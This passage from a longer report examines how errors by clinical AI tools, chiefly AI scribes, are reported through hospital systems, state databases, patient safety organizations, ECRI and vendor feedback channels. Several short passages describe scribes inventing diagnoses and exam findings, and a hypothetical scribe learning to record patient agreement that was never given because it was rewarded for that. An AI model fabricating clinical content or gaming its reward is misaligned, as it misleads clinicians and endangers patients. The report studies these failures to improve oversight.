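MedStar Health has added an option to its safety reporting system for staff to flag a possible problem with AI. At the meeting that Healthcare Innovation covered, Ratwani called it "a weak solution" that wouldn't catch many problems, because staff often don't suspect the AI. MedStar uses it anyway because it needed a way to report these problems immediately.

MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools. Ratwani compared these tests to one from Leapfrog, a non-profit organization that rates hospitals, in which hospitals enter dangerous orders for made-up patients to see whether their software warns them. A hospital might similarly test an AI scribe by playing it the same recorded visits every few months and checking the doses in its notes. This would find errors even if no clinician had noticed any.

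In March 2026, Duke Health was introducing its own flag for safety reports involving AI. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes the planned review. When someone flags a report, a clinician who understands AI and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review. The clinical reviewer records how severe the event was, what caused it and what harm it could have done, even if it did none. Each AI tool also has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for it, help find the root cause and must then carry out the fix.

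Duke also has an inbox for concerns that aren't safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use or seems unfair to some patients. The inbox may be more useful than the flag for finding alignment-relevant failures. A doctor who deletes a false foot examination from a draft note has probably prevented any harm, and is unlikely to think of it as a safety event. But if ten doctors each report such an error to the inbox, the governance team can see the pattern.

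The team tracks both kinds of report on dashboards that sort them by severity, tool and location. Joyce and colleagues call the counts "normalized", which suggests that Duke divides them by some measure of use, but they don't say which. If the measure is the number of notes drafted, the team could tell whether a scribe was getting worse or just being used more.

Economou directs the program that the paper describes. Neither Duke nor MedStar appears to have published how many AI reports it has received. Duke's procedure, like MedStar's, has a weak first step because someone has to suspect the AI and tick the box. The colleague who assumed that the doctor had typed "daily" would leave it blank. Joyce and colleagues mention that some health systems partly address this weakness by requiring an AI specialist to review any safety report that might involve AI, so the reporter doesn't have to make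 the connection. The specialist would need to know which tools each clinic uses, and the paper recommends that hospitals keep a searchable inventory of them.

Most hospitals probably have less than this. Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI. At Bryan Health, one of their examples, five groups of specialists each ask 12 questions about a proposed AI tool before anyone uses it, but the organization was still working out how to oversee tools already in use.

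Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, is encouraging more hospitals and practices to flag AI errors in safety reports. Its incentive scheme for clinicians, MIPS, rewards them for completing "improvement activities". One of those for 2026 is to add a field for "AI-attributable events" to a safety reporting system, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*. The field must cover near misses as well as harm. The definition oddly includes any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, so a dose calculator with fixed rules would count, while a scribe that only drafts notes arguably would not. Two organizations that add the field could count quite different things.

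### What Pennsylvania found in its reports

The best public evidence on AI in hospital reports comes from Pennsylvania, which requires hospitals and some other facilities to report events to a state database even when nobody was hurt. The database received more than 300,000 reports in 2024. About 4% of its reports concern serious events, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, an interview with the data director of the state's Patient Safety Authority.

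The Patient Safety Authority looked for AI in a limited sample of these reports and published the results in Taylor's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (October 2025). AI was mainly used to watch for patients about to get out of bed, interpret data from monitors, read scans and take dictation. "Very few" reports described it as a cause of the event, and Taylor gives no exact number. Far more often, AI had detected a problem or was being used to prevent one. In several reports, for example, it found something on a scan that a person had missed. In others, it correctly predicted that a patient was about to leave the bed, but staff couldn't get there before the patient fell.

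Clinicians are much more likely to report AI's help than its errors, so these results don't show that AI helps more often than it harms. Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool each miss 10% of 1,000 fractures, independently of each other. The AI catches 90 of the radiologist's 100 misses, which could produce up to 90 reports of AI correcting a human mistake. The radiologist also catches 90 of the AI's 100 misses, but nobody reports those because finding fractures is the radiologist's job. Only the ten fractures that both missed could lead to reports of AI errors, and those reports may not mention the AI. Reports that favour the AI would outnumber reports against it by at least nine to one, even though the AI and the radiologist are equally accurate.

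The sample included two kinds of failure. In one, AI misread an image. In the other, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many more notifications that staff felt overwhelmed, which reportedly delayed their discovery of an urgent finding. The second may be relevant to AI alignment, though the published description is too short to be sure. If the developers had rewarded the program for missing nothing, a more capable version might produce just as many alerts, even though staff want to see the urgent one first.

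Pennsylvania's reporting form has no field for AI. The Patient Safety Authority asks staff to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, along with the software's name, so that its analysts can find the report. Jones thinks large language models could also help find these reports, because they can recognize a concept that reporters describe in different words. But a model would have difficulty identifying a report as AI-related if its author didn't know AI was involved, unless the model also had a list of the hospital's AI tools.

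It is also unclear what counts as an AI event. Jones asks whether clinicians should report a recommendation from decision support software that they rejected as inappropriate. Under AHRQ's definition, the recommendation would be a near miss if following it could have harmed the patient. Jones suspects that many clinicians see such recommendations as an expected part of working with AI. If they don't report them for that reason, the state would not learn that a tool regularly gives bad advice until a clinician follows it.

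The Authority's newsletter also describes a nurse who noticed that a pager had stopped receiving heart alarms. The nurse sent it a test page, then tested every other pager on the unit, and none worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but the other units hadn't noticed. A clinician who finds a wrong sentence in an AI note has no equally simple way to check whether the scribe makes the same mistake for other doctors, because that would require access to their notes and recordings.

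### How a PSO works

Patient safety organizations (PSOs) let hospitals learn from each other's mistakes without creating evidence for people who might sue them. Congress set up the PSO program in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A PSO contracts with hospitals and other providers to collect and analyse their safety reports, and it can be a company, a non-profit or a public body. Insurers, regulators and accreditors can't be PSOs. Hospitals choose whether to join one, and PSOs get no federal money for the work. There were 108 PSOs in 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025), a review by the federal health department's inspector general.

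The Act protects "patient safety work product", which is information that could make care safer or better and that a hospital collects or creates to report to a PSO, and then does report. With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain it for a lawsuit through a subpoena or discovery, and those who hold it must keep it confidential. The protection does not cover medical records, billing and discharge information, or any other original record about the patient or provider.

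In the case of the scribe's error, the signed note that reads "daily" is part of the medical record, so a patient's lawyer could obtain it. The Act would protect the safety office's analysis of why the doctor missed the error if the office wrote it to send to a PSO. The Act probably wouldn't protect the vendor's log of the draft, because the vendor created the log for its own purposes.

A hospital can still give the vendor or the FDA the basic facts of an AI error, but it can't share the protected analysis as freely, and the vendor may need that analysis most. A vendor that receives one wrong note might treat it as a glitch. Its engineers would have something to fix if they also received an analysis that compared the note with 14 similar ones and found that the AI scribe confuses "weekly" with "daily" when two people talk at once.

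Hospitals aren't sure how well the protection works. HHS OIG interviewed five PSOs, four hospitals and several experts, and some described state inspectors asking for protected documents and state courts interpreting the Act in conflicting ways. Some hospitals stay out of the program because they fear lawsuits. Experts at one patient advocacy organization worried instead that hospitals may report an event to a PSO solely to keep it from the patient's family. HHS OIG didn't establish whether this happens.

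Most of the PSOs interviewed don't accept reports from patients, partly because it's unclear whether the Act protects such reports. This matters more for AI scribes than for most hospital equipment because patients can spot errors in a visit note that clinicians would miss. If the note records a foot exam that never happened, a patient reading it online would know it was wrong, but the doctor's colleagues would have no reason to doubt it. The patient can complain to the hospital, but may not know that an AI scribe wrote the note.

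### Do the Common Formats have a field for AI?

AHRQ's standard event report forms had no module for AI as of September 2024 (AHRQ, 2024). The hospital forms have had modules for blood products, devices, falls, infections, medication, childbirth, pressure ulcers, surgery and blood clots. The device module has covered problems with health software since 2012.

A hospital could classify the scribe's erroneous "daily" as a medication event, because the dose was wrong, or as a device event, because software was involved. Either way, the reporter would probably have to mention the AI in the free-text description. AHRQ points out that these descriptions, unlike the structured fields, cannot be aggregated across hospitals. AHRQ's recent work shows that language models have made this less of a limitation, but a national count of AI events would still depend on what people happened to write. The formats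 for particular settings cover only hospitals, nursing homes and community pharmacies, while many AI scribes are used in doctors' offices.

AHRQ has considered giving software more prominence before. The National Quality Forum's *Common Formats Expert Panel Comments Triaged to Panel* (2019) records a proposal to separate health software from the device module in a related set of forms, which reviewers use to search patients' charts for harm. The panel recommended against it because early trials had found almost no software events. But its members also observed that many software problems affect a whole system and don't commonly appear in charts. This undermines the panel's reason, since reviewers who look only at charts will find few software events however many there are. They could easily miss AI errors in the same way.

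Adding a field would not guarantee that people fill it in. The research company Westat (2014) worked with two large patient safety organizations on reports about health software. In the database of one, ECRI, only 4% of events had any response to the questions about whether such software was involved.

Suppose an AI field had a similar response rate, with staff answering it on a random 4% of 50,000 reports. If 500 of the reports involved AI, staff would identify about 20 of them. An analyst who treated the blanks as "no" would conclude that AI was involved in 0.04% of events, when the true share is 1%. Dividing by the 2,000 reports with an answer would give the right figure, but only because the example assumes that staff answer at random. Real staff might be more likely to answer when they already suspect the AI, which would make the estimate too high.

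Many PSOs don't use AHRQ's forms, the Common Formats. In AHRQ's 2023 survey, 23 of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals used some version of them. Of the five PSOs that HHS OIG interviewed, four used modified versions and the fifth used something else. Adding a field for AI to the Common Formats would therefore reach only some hospitals, and some PSOs might change its wording.

### The repository in the 2023 executive order

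PSOs can send their reports, in the Common Formats, to the Network of Patient Safety Databases (NPSD), which AHRQ runs. A contractor removes identifying details, and AHRQ publishes national trends. The network held 3,766,017 events from 2010 through 2025, according to AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*. AHRQ warns there that the reports aren't a representative sample and can't be used to calculate how often events happen.

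Most patient safety organizations (PSOs) have never contributed much to the Network of Patient Safety Databases. In 2022, only three of the 44 PSOs that worked with hospitals sent it any reports, 200,110 in total. One PSO told HHS OIG that it collects 500,000 a year. AHRQ can't require PSOs to take part, and they see little benefit in it because the published analysis is too general to help their members.

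President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 directed the health department to set up an AI safety program with patient safety organizations. According to AHRQ's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024), the program would have had to write a common framework for identifying clinical errors caused by AI, and specifications for a central repository to track incidents that harmed patients or others, including through bias. It would then have analysed the data and sent recommendations to hospitals and others. The notice required the program only to specify the repository, not to build it, although Fierce Biotech summarized the task as recording reports of unsafe healthcare practices involving AI.

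AHRQ held a public online meeting about the program on November 15, 2024. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. There is no sign that the repository continued after that. In August 2026, ECRI was still complaining that health care has no central system for tracking how often AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs.

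The older network still exists, and AHRQ could use it to look for AI errors without a new order, because the 2005 Act already authorizes AHRQ to develop data standards for it. So far AHRQ has used AI to read the reports but doesn't seem to have published a search for errors made by AI. AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights* lists an analysis in which software looked for common themes in the free text of 57,234 reports that didn't fit any standard event type. AHRQ could use the same method to search for mentions of scribes, chatbots and prediction models, and trying this would take little effort.

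The inspector general recommends that AHRQ use newer technology in other ways. AI could convert hospitals' own reports into the Common Formats. Alternatively, each hospital could run the same query on its own data and share only the result, which might reassure hospitals that worry about sending reports to the government. The web page for HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* lists this recommendation as still open, with an update due in March 2027. AHRQ has finished two of the other three recommendations, on involving patients and on explaining how the network protects hospitals' data.

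### Voluntary, blinded reporting

With no federal program, two private organizations have tried to set expectations. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. In September 2025 they published seven elements of responsible AI use, and the fifth is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of safety events.

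*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from Joint Commission and CHAI, advises hospitals to record AI events in their existing incident systems and, where appropriate, to send details without patients' identities to a patient safety organization or similar body. These reports are "blinded", which means that others can learn what happened but not where. If the tool is a regulated device, hospitals should also use the FDA's channels. The guidance gives unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major loss of performance after an update as examples of AI events. The last two are encouraging inclusions because traditional incident forms are designed to record a single case.

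Blinding reports by removing hospital names can hide whether ten fractures missed by AI came from ten hospitals or from one. Giving each hospital a code that only the organization collecting the reports could decode would keep this information without revealing names.

The guidance favors voluntary reporting because it might avoid "stifling regulatory burden" and leave room for innovation. CHAI's members include companies that would bear that burden and so have an interest in the argument. The argument has some merit, since people tend to report more openly to an organization that can't punish them. But PSOs have offered voluntary, confidential reporting for almost 20 years, and only three of them sent data to the national network in 2022. Calling for more voluntary reporting seems unlikely to produce a national picture of AI errors.

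CHAI published detailed AI governance playbooks in 2026, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a certification in responsible AI use. Both are voluntary. The certification assesses how hospitals and health systems manage AI but does not approve products, as the trade magazine 24x7 notes. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five areas and the playbooks' eight elements. Reporting to outside bodies was a separate element in the 2025 guidance, but neither list has a heading for it. The standards on monitoring safety may still cover such reporting.

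CHAI's planned Health AI Registry seems to have become a collection of model cards, which are standard summaries of what an AI model is for and how well it works, rather than a place to report errors. The 2025 guidance mentioned the "upcoming" registry as an example of how voluntary reporting could improve care. By February 2026, CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) was describing a public registry for model cards, with a common intake pathway for vendors and health systems. The description doesn't mention events or errors. A test version had opened to founding partners in late 2025. CHAI has fewer than ten staff, so it would struggle to investigate many reports anyway. Model cards could still help others investigate errors, for instance by showing whether a vendor had tested its product on patients like the one affected.

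Radiologists already have a registry that is closer to what the guidance describes. Participating hospitals automatically send the American College of Radiology data on the results of certain AI tools, according to Joyce and colleagues. The college tells each hospital how its tools are performing and looks for wider trends, which it can spot sooner than a single hospital could. Because the data arrive automatically, the registry could reveal that a detector had started missing faint fractures even if no radiologist had reported the problem.

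### What ECRI does with a report

ECRI has collected reports about faulty medical technology through its Problem Reporting Network since 1972, and it added a pathway for AI in August 2026. The service is free and confidential. Clinicians and health systems can report suspected AI errors, wrong outputs or unsafe behaviour, whether or not they reached a patient. ECRI accepts reports about clinical and operational uses, so an AI scribe should qualify even though the FDA probably doesn't regulate it.

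ECRI triages every report, and its clinical and engineering experts investigate. They then tell the sender what they found, a step hospitals often skip. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report describing the problem and recommending what to do, and it informs manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. It also uses the reports it receives for its annual lists of the main hazards in health care.

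If ECRI received a report about the scribe, its engineers could test the software on recordings of a doctor prescribing a weekly drug and count how often it writes "daily". If the error recurred, ECRI could publish a hazard report to warn every hospital with the same product. If it didn't recur, the engineers would need the original recording and the software version, which ECRI has no legal power to make a vendor provide. An unannounced update could also have removed or hidden the fault before the tests began.

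The Problem Reporting Network is separate from the PSO that ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. That PSO has gathered more than eight million reports, over twice as many as the national network held at the end of 2025. Reporting to the PSO gives a hospital the legal privilege provided by the 2005 Act. ECRI also promises to keep reports to the Problem Reporting Network confidential, but that promise does not carry the same privilege. The advantage of the Problem Reporting Network is that ECRI openly uses it to warn manufacturers and other hospitals.

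ECRI announced the pathway along with a small survey in which nearly a third of respondents had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading. ECRI doesn't yet appear to have published how many AI reports it has received through the pathway, or any hazard report based on one.

### Who can tell whom

The obstacles to sharing data differ by channel. Some are legal, but others exist only because nobody recorded the AI's involvement or chose to send the data.

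| Where the report is | Who else can learn from it | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own system | The vendor, the FDA, the state or ECRI, if the hospital sends them the facts | Analysis that the hospital prepared for its PSO, with limited exceptions |
| Pennsylvania's database | Facilities across the state, through published patterns and advice | That AI was involved, if the reporter didn't write it |
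| PSO | Member hospitals, and the national network if the PSO takes part | Confidential details, including which hospital reported |
| National network (NPSD) | Anyone, through published trends | Hospitals' identities, rates, and most of the detail in individual reports |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | The reporter, and also manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if ECRI finds a risk | Confidential details of the report |
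| CHAI's registry | Anyone who reads the public model cards | Errors in use, judging by CHAI's description in February 2026 |

Three hospitals could each catch the same AI scribe writing "daily" instead of "weekly" and each report it to a different PSO. Each PSO would have only one case, probably filed under medication errors. Analysts at the national network could connect the cases only if all three PSOs sent their reports there and all three reporters named the scribe. Any one of the hospitals could start an investigation by writing to ECRI. The vendor could see the pattern first, but only if the hospitals also told the vendor.

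## What do feedback buttons and vendor channels capture?

Many AI tools have a feedback button next to the output, so a clinician can report an error to the vendor in a few seconds. The vendor's software can also record every word a doctor changes in a draft, which can reveal errors that nobody reports. But vendors collect this information mainly to improve their products, and a doctor's dislike of a note doesn't necessarily mean the note is unsafe.

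### Stars, thumbs and comments

Abridge, a large vendor of AI scribes, puts a star rating and a comment box at the bottom of each draft note. Clinicians can also email its support team. Abridge's *Report a Spelling Error in a Generated Note* instructs clinicians to choose a star rating and then type the correction in the comment box. A doctor who finds one wrong drug name in an otherwise excellent note might still give it five stars, and anyone who looks only at low ratings would then miss the error.

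Other tools ask for a reason. Commure, another vendor, follows its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with tick-boxes and a text box that holds 3,000 characters. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a tool that clinicians rate from 1 to 10, choosing reasons such as hallucination or omission. The project team reviews the reported incidents every month.

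Clinicians rarely press the buttons in everyday work. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot built into the electronic record at an academic medical center. Over about seven months, users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Residents used the chatbot often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more often. The share of visits rated at Abridge seems to be similarly low. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* (Oberst, Liang and Lipton) reports that the company collected "tens of thousands" of star ratings in three months while handling hundreds of thousands of visits a week. Even at 200,000 visits a week, those ratings would cover less than 4% of visits.

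Formal evaluations get more responses. When Kaiser Permanente tested Abridge over six months, 1,306 users left 8,986 star ratings and 3,600 comments, according to Abridge's *New Peer-Reviewed AI Research from Kaiser Permanente in NEJM AI* (2025). *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that 33 users in a Russian project to test and monitor mammography software gave 8,406 responses and disagreed with the AI in 20.8% of them.

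A thumbs-down also depends on who is rating. In the cardiology department that Unell and colleagues studied, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians may have needed more detail or noticed more mistakes. Unell's team also trained a simple model to predict a thumbs-down before the chatbot had answered. The model scored 0.719 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only slightly lower when it used just the user's job, the user's department, and which language model would answer, without the text of the question. If nurses did most of the rating instead of physicians, the chatbot's approval rating would probably rise even if its answers stayed the same.

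Some complaints have nothing to do with errors. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026), a paper on an assistant for general practices, lists the 14 thumbs-down ratings the assistant received in four months of testing. At least four came from practice managers who wanted to add or edit user accounts, which the assistant couldn't do.

Ratings can be misleading about alignment-relevant failures. A chatbot that accepts a doctor's false premise may well get a thumbs-up, and a note that records a normal heart examination that never happened could easily get five stars. Abridge's average of 4.3 stars for visits in English shows that the doctors who rated their notes were mostly satisfied, but it is weak evidence about errors they didn't notice.

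### The comments from UCSF's doctors

The most detailed study of scribe feedback comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that doctors typed into the Abridge app between June 2024 and October 2025. The scribe drafted notes for 50,123 outpatient visits with 470 physicians. Only 467 of those visits (0.93%) had a comment. The comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, and one physician sent 151 of them, nearly a third.

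Dai's team used software that converts each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and then groups comments with similar numbers. The first attempt worked poorly. The software left 148 comments out of any group, although many clearly described safety problems. The researchers read through the groups and discarded four that contained praise, one-word answers, fragments such as "Hi", or other material unrelated to safety. One of the four was praise for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome". They then ran the software again on the remaining 390 comments, and the new groups separated the types of error more clearly. (They report discarding 77 comments, but their own table puts 92 in those four groups.)

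| What the comments were about | Comments | Share of the 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug names, doses or instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing discussions of surgery, diagnoses or examination findings | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or history attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organization | 34 | 8.7% |
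| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| History of the illness, sometimes with the plan | 28 | 7.2% |

Dai and colleagues call the 390 comments safety-related, a broad label given that they include complaints about formatting and missing phone numbers. The 72 comments about medication are 18.5% of this mixed set, which is different from the share of notes with a medication error. They amount to about one for every 700 visits, but this isn't the error rate because doctors can correct a dose without telling anyone.

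The sleep medicine group seems to come mainly from one specialist who commented a great deal, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. An equally prolific cardiologist might have produced a cardiology group. When the researchers limited each physician to ten comments, which affected five people, a sleep group of 13 comments remained. At least three of those must have come from someone else, so more than one doctor may have had the problem. Medication errors made up 21 of the 101 comments left after the cap, so their prominence doesn't depend on a few prolific doctors.

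The team also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other vendors' scribes. Some described scribes inventing diagnoses and examination findings, which could be relevant to AI alignment. Others thought the scribe prevented mistakes that doctors make when they type and listen at the same time.

The study is good evidence that scribes make dangerous kinds of error in real visits and that doctors will describe some of them in a comment box. It can't show how common the errors are or how many patients they could have harmed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as signals that safety issues exist.

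Doctors reported concerns far more often when researchers asked them directly. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis Health to fill in a survey, which took a median of 38 seconds, about some of their AI drafts. The physicians had at least one concern about 32% of the 356 notes they assessed, and rated an error in 19 notes (5.3%) as a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. The scribe, year and doctors may all have differed from UCSF's, but much of the gap between 32% and 0.93% is probably because these doctors were asked directly. Even so, most volunteers assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite repeated reminders.

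### Edits as a measure of error

Editing a draft requires no extra work from the doctor, so edits could reveal many errors that never appear in a comment. Vendors have long used edits as evidence of quality. Nabla's *Evaluating Medical Note Generation* (2023) cited the fact that clinicians edited only 5% of the company's notes as a sign of its models' precision. At UC Davis, physicians edited about 85% of the notes for which its vendor supplied figures. Nabla's notes may have been much better, the two companies may have counted edits differently, or Nabla's users may have checked less carefully.

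The UC Davis vendor divided the number of word changes by the number of words in the final note. By that measure, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. Suppose a doctor corrects "daily" to "weekly" in a 400-word note. The score is

$\frac{1}{400} = 0.25\%$

and the note looks almost perfect. If another doctor changes 100 words of an accurate note to suit personal taste, the score is 25%. The measure would rank the harmless rewrite as 100 times worse than an error that multiplies a dose by seven. The vendor could also supply note-level figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, because of technical problems.

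Doctors also differ widely in how much they edit drafts. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one UC Davis physician to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classifies 13.5% of its clinicians as heavy editors, who probably restructured whole drafts. Their drafts lost about eight times as many everyday terms as those of moderate editors.

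Reading the edits is more informative than counting words. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes from UC Irvine's clinics. Of these edits, 27.3% involved medication and 40% involved tests or procedures, while changes of tone or certainty were much rarer. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg". But an edit about medication doesn't prove that the draft was wrong, because the doctor may have added a detail that nobody mentioned during the visit.

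In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 visits documented with a commercial AI scribe. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's inputs don't support. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit. Counting all of these changes as corrections would overstate the scribe's errors.

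Training on clinicians' edits could also make the scribe worse. Jeong's team, most of whom work or interned at Abridge, trained three small language models on simulated edits to hospital summaries. Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians had written, but also made the models add more unsupported content. Suppose doctors often add "heart sounds normal" after examining a patient without speaking. A model trained on their final notes could learn to write the phrase whether or not anyone had listened to the heart. When the researchers removed unsupported and purely personal edits before training, they kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the extra fabrication.

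Edits also can't reveal an error that the doctor overlooks. The doctor who signed the note with "daily" in it changed nothing, so the draft would look acceptable in the vendor's data. The colleague who found the error in the patient's record two days later probably had no access to the scribe's feedback button. Other errors leave no edit because doctors never use the text. Clinicians sometimes use a scribe only for the sections they trust, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. A scribe could therefore write bad treatment plans without anyone correcting them.

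### What vendors do with a comment

Abridge says its team reads all the feedback clinicians submit. Oberst and colleagues, who work there, give examples of problems the company found through comments. The scribe might misspell a newly released drug or confuse a parent with an infant patient. If a patient misstates a diagnosis and the doctor corrects it, the company needs to check that the note contains the doctor's version. Abridge turns such cases into tests for later versions, and tries updates with specially trained clinicians before releasing them widely. More recently, Abridge has described sorting comments and edits into more than 50 categories of error and using other AI models to evaluate thousands of notes a day.

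The fullest account of comments leading to repairs comes from Canvas Medical, which makes a scribe called Hyperscribe. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) categorizes 107 comments from about three months of use. Eight described information attributed to the wrong person. One clinician wrote that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The engineers traced the fault to vague instructions about identifying speakers, rewrote the instructions and switched to a different speech recognition model. Such complaints then fell sharply.

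Errors made up 79% of the comments in September and 30% in December. The drop is encouraging, but it could also reflect frustrated doctors no longer commenting, and the paper doesn't give the number of visits each month. In the company's tests of successive versions, the largest improvement came when it switched to newer underlying models, so feedback may explain only part of the improvement. The company also recorded "customer education" as an outcome seven times. Educating users is sometimes the right response, but it can also leave a fault in the product and make users responsible for avoiding it.

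Feedback can also shape a vendor's idea of a good note. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) turned comments and ratings from about 22,000 visits into a list of 25 yes-or-no questions about a note's assessment and plan. The list predicted star ratings with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for a list written without feedback. One sample question is whether the note documents that the patient understood and agreed with the plan. If a vendor rewarded a scribe for a "yes", the scribe might learn to record agreement that the patient never expressed. Zhou's team used the list only to evaluate notes, and it detected irrelevant sentences they had deliberately inserted.

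A vendor that relies on clinicians' comments will miss errors that clinicians don't notice. Headway's *How we built Scribe* reports that the company's auditors review a random sample of all notes, in addition to every note that a clinician marks as unsatisfactory or that fails an automated check. The random sample gives them a chance of finding errors that both the clinician and the automated check missed.

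### When feedback becomes a complaint

If the product is a medical device, some feedback has legal consequences. A radiologist who types "missed an obvious fracture" into a detector's comment box has made a complaint under the FDA's definition, because the comment alleges a deficiency. A thumbs-down without a comment is harder to classify, because it might mean that the software was slow. Liu's *Complaint Files*, a set of FDA training slides on an earlier version of the rule, explains that manufacturers have to work out many such details themselves. An edit to the AI's text contains no allegation, so it probably never counts as a complaint, even if many doctors delete the same false sentence.

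According to Liu, a designated unit at the company evaluates each complaint and decides whether to investigate it and whether the company must report it to the FDA. Isolated or minor problems can end there, but recurring or severe ones should go to a separate process for finding and removing the cause. If three doctors each report a false examination, their comments should prompt a wider inquiry, provided that someone recognizes them as the same problem.

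The current rule, in the eCFR's *Control of records*, lets a manufacturer skip investigating a complaint if it has already investigated a similar one and records why it skipped the new one. This is riskier for AI than for a casing that cracks when dropped, because two missed fractures can look alike but have different causes if the company updated the model between them. The manufacturer must also record any reply to the person who complained, but the rule doesn't require a reply.

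Most AI scribes probably don't count as medical devices in the United States, so none of this applies to them. A comment that a scribe wrote "daily" instead of "weekly" is ordinary customer feedback, and the vendor can decide what to do with it.

### Whether hospitals and other customers find out

Some vendors let a hospital see its own clinicians' feedback. Commure's *AI User Feedback* describes a dashboard where administrators can read each rating and comment beside the note it concerns. The dashboard marks entries as "New" or "Viewed", which shows whether someone has opened a comment but not whether anyone has fixed the problem. A hospital's safety office could check such a dashboard every week for errors that never reached its incident system. UCSF also obtained its doctors' comments, which Dai's study relied on.

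Other customers generally don't have such a view. Abridge's published examples of faults don't include dates, software versions or the number of notes affected, so a hospital couldn't use them to find errors in its own records. No vendor appears to publish a running list of clinical errors that its users have reported.

Some vendors of electronic health records used to have contracts that forbade customers to share screenshots or discuss faults publicly. Congress acted against such terms in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Since 2020, federal rules have barred developers of certified health software from restricting most communication about users' experiences, and from stopping customers from reporting hazards to government agencies or patient safety organizations. A company that sells only an AI scribe may have no certified product, in which case these rules wouldn't cover it.

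There is little public evidence about secrecy in AI contracts, but Guo's study gives one example. UC Irvine used two commercial scribes, which the researchers call Vendor A and Vendor B to preserve "contractual and institutional confidentiality". Medication was involved in 32.2% of the edits to A's drafts and 22.1% of the edits to B's. The difference may only reflect which doctors used each product, since rheumatologists contributed 20 of A's notes and two of B's. But because the vendors are unnamed, another hospital that uses one of these scribes can't tell which figure is for its product.

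Lawyers who advise hospitals want contracts to give hospitals more access to vendors' data. In Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*, Shah points out that developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends audit rights, schedules for keeping and deleting data, and limits on the vendor's use of prompts and outputs to improve its models. The deletion schedules and limits on use protect patients' privacy, but they can make errors harder to fix. If the vendor deletes recordings after 30 days, nobody can later check whether the doctor said "weekly". If the vendor may not use a hospital's notes to improve its model, it may be unable to learn from the hospital's corrections unless the contract makes an exception.

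Federal disclosure rules may also weaken. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC, the government's health technology office, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove the requirement that certified record software include "model card" information about its AI. Even if the requirement stays, model cards wouldn't contain doctors' complaints, so a hospital that wants to hear about errors found elsewhere would need a contract that requires the vendor to report them.

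## How many AI errors go unreported, and where are they lost?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of clinical AI errors goes unreported. To do so, researchers would need a list of actual errors, compiled without relying on reports, and would then have to look for each one in the hospital's systems. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this twice for patient harm in general.

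### How much harm hospitals miss

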